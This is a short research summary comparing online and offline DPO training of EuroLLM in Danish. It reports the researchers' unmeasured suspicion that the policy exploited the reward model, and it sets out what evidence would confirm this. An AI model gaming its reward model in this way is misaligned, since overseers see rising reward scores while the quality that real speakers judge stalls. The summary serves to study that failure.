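Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM in Danish with online DPO, in which the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes. The policy's test scores stayed within 0.2 points of where they started, while training on a fixed set of pairs raised them by about 0.6. The researchers suspect that the policy exploited the reward model and amplified its biases, but they didn't measure this. The online version also chose from 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, which could explain some of the difference. To show exploitation, they would need to find that the reward model's scores kept rising while Danish speakers' ratings stopped improving or fell.
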